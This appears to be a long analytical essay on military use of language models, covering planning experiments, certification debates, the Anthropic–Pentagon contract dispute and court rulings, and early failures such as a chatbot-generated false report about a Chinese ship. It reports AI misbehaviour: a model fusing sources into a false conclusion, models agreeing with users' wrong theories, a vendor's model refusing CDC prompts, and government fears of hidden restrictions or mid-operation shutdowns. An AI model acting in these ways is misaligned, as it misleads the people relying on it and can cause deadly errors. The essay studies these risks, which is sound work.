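These results quantify Denzel's worry about fluent documents that lack judgement, and they suggest that leaving a model unchecked during mission analysis is risky. They only partly support his claim about prompts and data. Raising a model's reasoning effort changed its score by at most 0.08 and sometimes lowered it, but the stronger model scored higher in three of four comparisons within a family, so better models may close some of the gap. The word limit also lowered scores, since GPT-6 Astra gained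 0.08 without it. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so an ordinary staff might score above or below 62% in the time available.

### Intelligence summaries for Marines in the Pacific

In intelligence work, language models in this limited role mostly translate, summarise and draft. In early 2025, two officers of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a force that deploys aboard ships, described this kind of use in interviews with O'Donnell (2025) for *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. According to a passage that OODA Loop reproduced, Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarise foreign news, and Captain Will Lowdon used AI to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports for his commanders. They said AI got through thousands of public articles, reports, images and videos far faster than they could by hand.

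One of the tools came from Vannevar Labs, a defence software company. Enzenauer said that it "filters all mentions" of the unit in foreign media and supplies a summary, which staff presented to commanders "probably biweekly" (Vannevar Labs, 2025). Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, told DefenseScoop that the unit also used a generative model to summarise situation reports.

The media summary suits a limited role well because the underlying articles are public, no one orders a strike on the basis of a press summary, and officers have time to check the originals. But an officer who cannot read the original language cannot check the translation, and no one can tell from the summary alone that the software has missed an article. Lowdon's reports matter more because commanders may act on them within hours. The only evidence that the tools saved time is the officers' own accounts.

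A small test in Finland supports the same division of labour. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and had it summarise a handbook and a mission report, which it did well. They concluded that summarising and drafting are the abilities armed forces can most readily use. But when they repeated a conversation on another day, Copilot listed different documents as worth summarising. The version they tested ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, and much of their material was Copilot's own description of its abilities.

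### Experiments in generating courses of action

Generating a course of action is harder than summarising, because the software has to propose what forces should do. In *COA-GPT*, an early experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo military doctrine, a description of the terrain and a list of friendly and enemy units. The model had to plan how a task force would cross a river, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. It assigned each unit one order, and the researchers played out the orders in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II.

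The researchers tested several versions of the system, generating five plans with each and running every plan ten times, for 50 runs per version. In some versions, a person corrected the plan once or twice, using instructions the researchers had fixed in advance. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times. The model drafted a plan in seconds, but its plans lost more friendly units than the expert's did. That may be because the expert could change orders throughout the battle, while the model's orders could not change once it began. People also supplied much of the content of the corrected plans, since the second correction said which unit should guard a particular bridge and told most of the others to attack the enemy's artillery.

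The scoring left out the problem Denzel describes. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly one, so the researchers had already decided how much a loss was worth. Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army takes up this weakness in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), which uses COA-GPT as its case study. He recalls the body counts of the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated enemy deaths to please superiors and the totals were a poor measure of the enemy's will to continue. He supports AI as an aid to planning but warns against defining success by a convenient number.

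The US Air Force has published more striking numbers from a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the first trial, in which American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario using conventional methods and then a similar one with AI tools. The Air Force said that with the tools they made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that machine errors were "on par with human error". But the crew had the tools only on the second run, so practice could explain part of the gain.

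In the second trial, in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write software to help choose a weapon for a given target. The tools produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). This is 400 times as many options in the same time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast, and published accounts do not reconcile the two figures.

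Some of the machines' options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes a general's example of this kind of mistake, choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Ohlund said the software's error rates were similar to people's, and that one change to a vendor's algorithm would have raised its share of valid options from about 70% to more than 90%.

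In the third trial, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain faced more varied problems, such as moving aircraft to new bases. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of those from people. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the AI systems took less than one.

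In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution. The organizers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them unfamiliar, unclassified data and problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could process it. The comparison was also between the best tool and typical human performance. Ohlund added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

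It is also unclear how much language models contributed to these results, because the Air Force has not said what technology each tool used. Ohlund named language models as a possible source of hallucinations, so some teams may have used them. But two tools in the second trial each produced more than 6,000 ranked solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which looks more like conventional optimization software than a chatbot. The DASH figures are good evidence that some software can quickly find workable tactical options, but they provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT or Claude can.

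Results like these still challenge the case for a narrow role. If software produces more valid options than people do, limiting it to summaries wastes that ability. The best reply is that people can check whether a tactical option is sound, for example whether the aircraft has enough fuel or the weapon works through cloud, but have no comparable way to check a campaign's priorities. This is a reason to base the limit on the kind of question rather than the stage of planning, and to let software propose tactical options wherever someone can test them.

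Newer trials have added little public evidence on quality. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), the Air Force's account of a 2026 DASH trial, officials praise the tools but give no performance figures. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean system and notes that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited, partly because of military secrecy.

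### Whether a limited role stays limited

A model's role can widen without anyone ordering the change. The staffs Denzel describes, who treated a recommendation as a decision, had presumably not changed their rules. The product looked finished and, by his account, they faced no immediate consequences that would make them stop. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, would also widen a model's role.

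Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH trial, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and good foundations to build on. That fits the idea of a staff aid, provided someone has time to complete the rest. If a headquarters uses the minutes it saves to issue orders sooner, that work may not get done.

Developers are meanwhile extending the tools. The Air Force tried several together in a May 2026 experiment covered by DefenseScoop, and it wants to move the ones it validates onto classified networks. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's guide to planning with AI agents, cites results from the Pacific and European commands but does not explain how the saving was measured. Three of the four MA-Bench authors work for Scale AI. Their benchmark found large gaps in the models' mission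 analysis, and faster planning leaves staff less time to find them.

The evidence for a limited role comes mostly from participants' own accounts, and neither the Japanese case nor the Marine college had a comparison group. A fairer test would give matched staffs the same problem, let only one use a model, and have outside planners grade the plans without knowing which staff had used it. The test would also need a time limit, because Denzel's method depends on planners having time to compare several frames and find the flaws in each.

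## The case for proving dependability first

Limiting a language model's role works only if staff notice its mistakes, and some critics think this asks too much of busy officers. They argue that no general-purpose commercial model should influence a military decision until someone has shown that it is dependable for that use. The strictest doubt that such a model can ever meet that standard. Others want the military to adopt AI quickly but expand its testing just as quickly.

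### Standards for safety-critical systems

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticised the vendors' advisory role, and her colleagues make the strict version of this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on commercial models in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They argue that models built for general use cannot meet the standards for safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people, such as flight controls or a reactor's emergency shutdown. They conclude that militaries may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

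Under such standards, engineers first state what a system is for and the conditions in which it will run. They then list the ways it could cause harm, set a tolerable failure rate for each, and trace every safety requirement through the design to a test. An inspector can follow the documents from a hazard to the evidence that the design controls it.

A commercial language model fits this procedure badly. Its vendor trains it for students, programmers and lawyers as well as soldiers, so there is no single use to test it against. Engineers cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty part, because what the model has learned is spread across billions of parameters. It is also hard to specify in advance what a correct answer must contain. The MA-Bench planning test needed 1,257 checklist items for ten invented crises.

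Testing alone is a slow way to show that serious errors are rare. If a model makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that it completes n independent test tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so testers need about 3/p tasks in a row without a dangerous error to be 95% confident that the true rate is below p. Showing that fewer than one summary in 1,000 omits a vital warning therefore takes about 3,000 consecutive summaries without an omission, and a competent analyst has to check each one against its sources. The test material must also resemble what the model would handle in a war. Testers have to start the count again for each new version, because it is a different model, and Defense Secretary Hegseth wants to be able to deploy new versions within 30 days of release.

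Engineers build safe systems out of unreliable parts by adding backups and checks. A headquarters could treat the model as one such part and rely on officers to catch its errors. The officers would then be the safety mechanism, so the same standards would require someone to measure how many errors they catch.

A defender of the models could also point out that nobody certifies human analysts to one error in 1,000. This is a fair objection to demanding near-zero error from software, but comparing the model with the analyst still requires measuring both error rates. The comparison should also allow for scale, because a model that serves many headquarters can repeat the same mistake in all of them. Khlaaf's argument is strongest for work that leads to a strike and weakest for travel forms. Campaign planning falls in between, since a bad assumption may lead to deaths months later.

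### Testing at the pace of adoption

Scharre (2026), executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, supports the department's emphasis on speed. He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture rather than concern about ethics. But he writes that assurance will need to catch up. Assurance is the testing and documentation meant to show that a system is dependable enough for a stated use.

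Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) takes a similar position, calling for new evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also notes that analysts tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and that language models tend to agree with their users, so an analyst with a wrong theory may get a well-written argument for it.

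The essay's main reason for testing is that troops will not use a tool they do not trust. After US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

The example supports testing but also shows its limits. The Army had fielded the Patriot in the 1980s and used it in an earlier war, so proving it dependable before first use might not have prevented the deaths. The failure was also obvious, and it led commanders to stop using the Patriot. If a language model leaves a warning out of a summary, investigators may never connect the omission to what happens next, and commanders may never learn that they have reason to stop using the model.

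*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would put the main test earlier, before the department awards a contract. It argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack come from a system's design, and that operators can do little about them once it is deployed. Certification would give Congress and the military shared evidence about where a system is likely to fail. Certifying a system before the award works better for a weapon whose design stays fixed for years than for a language model, which the vendor may replace before the contract begins.

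### Anthropic's two limits

The best-known fight over dependability began as a contract negotiation. Most of the public detail comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A University of Oxford commentary notes that the administration accepted these restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract. That autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance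 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, writing that the limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic believed that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. It also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

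Concerns about reliability explain the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. A more dependable model would make mass surveillance more effective, and Defense News reports that Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. The company told the court that dropping the limits would erode its founding purpose. It also had a commercial interest in selling to the military and in keeping its reputation for caution.

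Anthropic's demand was much narrower than Khlaaf's. Neither of its limits covered campaign planning or intelligence summaries, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Anthropic was content for the department to use Claude for this work, while Khlaaf wants proof of dependability first.

The department wanted no supplier to be able to veto a lawful operation, and it was especially vulnerable to a veto because it then depended on Claude for classified work. Hegseth's January strategy had required AI contracts to include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February 2026 he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets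 the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later remarked that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

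### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The list includes both of Anthropic's limits, but the contract allows the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes".

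OpenAI reconciles the two by tying its limits to existing law and policy. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. By 2 March the company had also added a clause barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from commercial brokers. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

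OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the ban applies wherever "Department policy requires human control", without dating that policy. If the department changed its policy, OpenAI and the department could disagree about which version applies.

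OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that screen a model's use for violations. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part. The contract repeats the directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be rigorously tested before deployment, but the published terms set no comparable requirement for campaign plans or intelligence summaries.

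OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI had a clear interest in this comparison, because it had just won business that Anthropic was losing. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms.

### Whether a vendor could disable its model

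Michael set out the government's technical case in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model might contain hidden biases.

Michael's distrust came partly from a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic put into the court record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that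 the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic gave Lin evidence that once the department is running a model, the company cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic can only supply a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before approving. The usage policy was a contractual promise that the company had no technical means of enforcing. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

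The remaining concern was the next version of the model. According to Lawfare, the government feared that Anthropic would build undisclosed guardrails into its products. Tests could miss a restriction that took effect only in rare circumstances, so the fear was not absurd, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had planted one. The closest case in the record was in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

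The same reasoning applies to any vendor that trains new versions of its models. OpenAI says it runs the safety software around its models and can update the classifiers, which gives it a form of live control that Anthropic lacked. The government may have good reasons to trust OpenAI more, but having less power over its product cannot be one of them.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws of different scope. The older one, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252 before Lin in California and the one under the 2018 act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,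 which is the only court that hears such cases.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that they feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to agreement. Agencies later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose its own vendors.

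The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having courts manage the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

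Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever. He also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from neighbouring words such as "sabotage" that "manipulate" meant deceptive, subversive acts. In her view, quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat.

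The laws' different wording explains part of the split, but not why the courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition. Anthropic and Katsas were also concerned with different kinds of dependability. Anthropic feared that Claude would make fatal mistakes if it acted without a person, while Katsas wrote that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause an operation to fail. An armed force has reason to worry about both, and a test for one kind of failure would not necessarily reveal the other.

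The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic says the government's actions have cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. Its supporters in court included people with no obvious stake in its revenue. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs from retired senior officers, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google.

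On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Who should decide what is good enough

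Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer makes a more measured version of this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the department, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about a tool that operations depend on. Voters can replace a president who misuses that tool, but they can't replace Amodei.

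Few critics dispute that leaders accountable to the public should set the rules. Foreign Policy agrees, and Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. This principle is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, but a weaker one for blacklisting a company that refuses its terms. It also doesn't settle which elected officials should decide. "All lawful uses" lets the military do whatever Congress has not restricted, subject to policies the department can rewrite.

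One company's refusal also does little to change how the military uses AI. An essay in Small Wars Journal observes that the government takes its requirements to another vendor, as it did when OpenAI signed. The University of Oxford commentary argues that contracts cannot substitute for governance that keeps up with AI-enabled warfare. Even a strict contract binds only the companies that sign it, and banning some uses does not show that a model is dependable for the others.

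Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that armies have never waited for perfect tools. An enemy will not pause while testers collect 3,000 clean summaries, and a headquarters that would otherwise leave intelligence unread may be better off with an imperfect model. Scharre can accept this argument because he wants testing to accompany adoption. It is harder to reconcile with Khlaaf's position, at least for urgent work that does not lead directly to a strike. But requiring a measured error rate for a stated use is far less demanding than requiring perfection, and without that measurement a commander cannot tell whether the imperfect model is better than none.

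## What the early failures show

Supporters and critics of military language models both argue from a few known failures, because the US Defense Department has published little about how often the models are wrong. The most cited are a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, a missile strike on an Iranian school, and translation errors in Israeli intelligence work. Only the ship report can be traced with much confidence to a chatbot. The school strike seems to have resulted from old data that nobody corrected, and it is unclear what kind of software made the Israeli errors.

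### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

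CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous people. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs US special forces in that region. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as saying the chatbot "fused together" public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The chatbot then wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying the components. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report. *AI Error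 Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

It is still unclear how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination and writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". The model may instead have read the manifest correctly but drawn far too strong a conclusion from it, since many parts that a nuclear program needs, such as vacuum pumps, also have ordinary industrial uses. Or it may have linked the ship to an intercepted message about a different one. The analyst's question could also have contributed, since asking whether any of the cargo could be used in a nuclear program invites a list of things that could. Nobody has published the question or the answer, and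 CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

Combining the sources may also have made the answer more convincing. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the traditional remedy of checking information against several sources. A reader could have believed that this report already met that standard because it drew on both public and secret material. But two sources support a claim only if each supports it on its own, and a chatbot's summary can hide that neither does.

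The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest and the intercepts. Anyone who approved the report for release could also have caught it, though the published accounts do not mention such a review. The commanders who received the report treated it as accurate. The officials who stopped the operation apparently did so after examining what the report was based on, which suggests that an earlier reader with the same access could have caught the mistake too.

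People made the decision and found the error, so defenders of rapid adoption can rightly say that the system worked in the end. The case also counts against the idea that staff will accept anything a machine produces. But the check came after commanders had begun to act, and the boarding might have gone ahead if the same officials had been busier that day.

The case is a bigger problem for those who would limit language models to staff work. The analyst used the chatbot to read a large amount of material, summarise it and draft a report, which are all tasks that this approach treats as suitable. The model did not choose a target or propose an operation, but its false summary was still dangerous because an intelligence report about nuclear components gives commanders a reason to act. The danger of a summary depends on what its readers will do with it, so a rule that allows all summarising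 and forbids all targeting would have allowed this use.

### What is known about the chatbot and the evidence

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government-built one. The difference may be small, since a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The chatbot had access to secret intercepts, so it probably ran on a classified network and was probably not one of the products on GenAI.mil, which is for unclassified work. Several candidates remain, so it would be wrong to attribute the error to Claude, ChatGPT or any other named model.

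Many news outlets repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it, and some garbled it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas the other accounts say the analyst produced the report and officials discovered the problem.

The government has neither confirmed nor denied the episode. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon gave CNN no comment, and US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official told Ornedo that, as a matter of policy, "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports", so the lack of a denial is only weak support for the story. The best support is that four people described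 the same sequence of events to CNN, and at least two of them agreed on each of the most dramatic details.

One of the four called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim depends on how China would have responded, and an older case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the US Navy shadowed a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, because US intelligence agencies believed it was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in a Saudi port found none, and the dispute ended with angry protests from Beijing. But China had agreed to that inspection, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous.

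The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed. In 2026 the mistake took less work. One of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and a single analyst could go from a question to a finished report by using AI twice.

The same sources described weak rules for preventing a repeat. Military and intelligence organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and no single standard governs how they verify AI output. Schuler notes that the department's general principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. A traceable report would have let readers see which claims came from a chatbot and which documents they were based on. In this case, officials learned that AI had been involved only when they investigated.

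### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Most of the dead were children. Iranian state media put the toll at about 165 in the first days, and the *New York Times* later reported at least 175, citing Iranian officials.

The school's building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base beside it, but Iran had walled the building off about ten years earlier. The *New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said officers at Central Command had worked out the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The target database still described the building as a military site.

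In 2019 an analyst recorded that the building was now a school, but the note never reached the database, so the school lacked the protection of a "no strike" list. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* centres on this missed note. Such failures are ordinary in large organisations, where a person can record a correct fact in one system while colleagues go on using another.

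Another check, target vetting, could have caught the mistake. In vetting, specialists review the intelligence before a strike to confirm that the place is what the database describes. This step was optional for this target, so an entry could go from the database to the strike list without a fresh review. A recent satellite picture might have been enough to raise doubts, since the building no longer opened onto the base.

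Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, blamed the institution. According to The Decoder, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he was struggling to fill targeting posts. Such a shortage would explain why old entries went unreviewed, but it is not evidence of what happened to this one.

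Wartime urgency is a weaker explanation. The strike came on the first day, when forces mostly hit targets that staffs have had time to prepare. The analyst's note was almost seven years old, so planners had years to correct the entry.

A similar mistake occurred without a language model in 1999, when US aircraft in NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military databases still listed the embassy at its old address, and an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the strike.

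### Whether Claude had a part in the Minab strike

Claude came under suspicion because Central Command was using it through the Maven Smart System when the war began. Published accounts of its work conflict. If Kane and Chaudhry are right that it generated the first day's targets, the school may have been on a list that Claude helped to produce. The source who spoke to CBS News said Claude had a more modest role, summarising intelligence, and Under Secretary Emil Michael said people drew up the target lists without AI.

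These accounts cannot all be complete, but none of them shows that Claude picked the school. Michael's statement isn't enough to rule that out, because he has a reason to protect the department's AI program. The evidence about the database is more useful because it explains the strike whichever account is right. The school's entry was wrong before Claude was connected to Maven. Either a model or an officer with a spreadsheet, ranking targets by importance from that entry, would have ranked the school as a military building.

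A language model could still have made things worse indirectly. Software that helps a command strike more targets also leads it to act on more outdated entries, unless the command puts more effort into checking them. Suppose that one entry in every 1,000 is out of date. This figure is invented, and the department has published no real one. A staff that strikes 500 targets would have about a 60% chance of hitting no outdated entries, while a staff that strikes 13,000, as US forces did in Iran, should expect to hit about 13.

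Supporters of AI can draw a different lesson. Comparing a database entry with scattered notes, old reports and new pictures is tedious, and an understaffed targeting section may never get to it. A language model with access to the analyst's note might have flagged the contradiction. This use is plausible, but a model limited to Maven's database could not have found the note. The model would have needed a connection to the system where the note was kept, and someone would have had to act on the warning.

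### Translation errors in Israeli intelligence

The Israeli cases come from an Associated Press investigation by Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025), *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies*. An Israeli intelligence officer told them the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Staff could then compare the results with Israel's own targeting systems.

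The officer described one error involving an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. Software translating into Hebrew chose the wrong meaning, and the people who verified the translation did not catch it at first. People talking about money could have ended up on a target list. The officer said he happened to be there and noticed the problem.

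A human or machine translator has to work out the meaning of such a word from context, and a short phone call may not provide enough. The software chooses one meaning, and the resulting Hebrew sentence mentions part of a weapon with no sign that the Arabic was ambiguous.

In the other case, the profiles of several people included a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, and the system treated those on it as potential militants. The spreadsheet listed at least 1,000 high school students taking exams in one part of Gaza. The officer said it was the only incriminating item in their files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not spotted it. It is unclear whether the software mistranslated the title or the targeting system gave a harmless document too much weight.

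The accounts of both incidents come from one anonymous officer, who said he caught each error himself. He also said he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations, which suggests that other errors were not caught before they affected targeting. The Israeli military told the Associated Press that its analysts use AI to help identify targets but examine them independently, together with senior officers. In the payment case, a similar check missed the error the first time.

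The role of language models is uncertain here too. The Microsoft records that the reporters reviewed showed heavy use of translation and transcription tools and of OpenAI's models, but did not specify which models. A translation service is a different product from a chatbot, even where the underlying technology is related. Whichever program was responsible, the incidents are good evidence of the dangers of machine translation in targeting, but poor evidence of how well ChatGPT would have handled the same calls.

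### Different errors need different checks

To prevent another false ship report, a headquarters could require analysts to link every important claim to a passage in a source document and have a second person read that passage. The second reader would quickly notice if the manifest or the intercepts did not mention nuclear components. If they mentioned something ambiguous, the reader would know that the report rested on an inference. The headquarters could also label reports that AI had helped to write, so that recipients knew which ones needed this check.

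The same procedure would have approved the strike in Minab, because the claim that the building was a military site matched its source, the target database. To prevent that error, someone has to check whether the source is still accurate. The database could show when a person last confirmed each entry, and a command could refuse to strike a target with an old entry until someone had examined recent pictures. Such a rule takes time and people, which is presumably why the vetting was optional. It would have done little in the case of the Chinese ship, because nothing suggests that the manifest was out of date.

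Checking a quotation against a translated transcript would not have exposed the mistaken Arabic word either, because the transcript contained the mistake. Only someone who could understand the original call was likely to catch it. Armies use machine translation because they have too few such people, so a realistic rule would reserve these people for the cases that matter most, such as when a translated phrase is the main evidence against someone.

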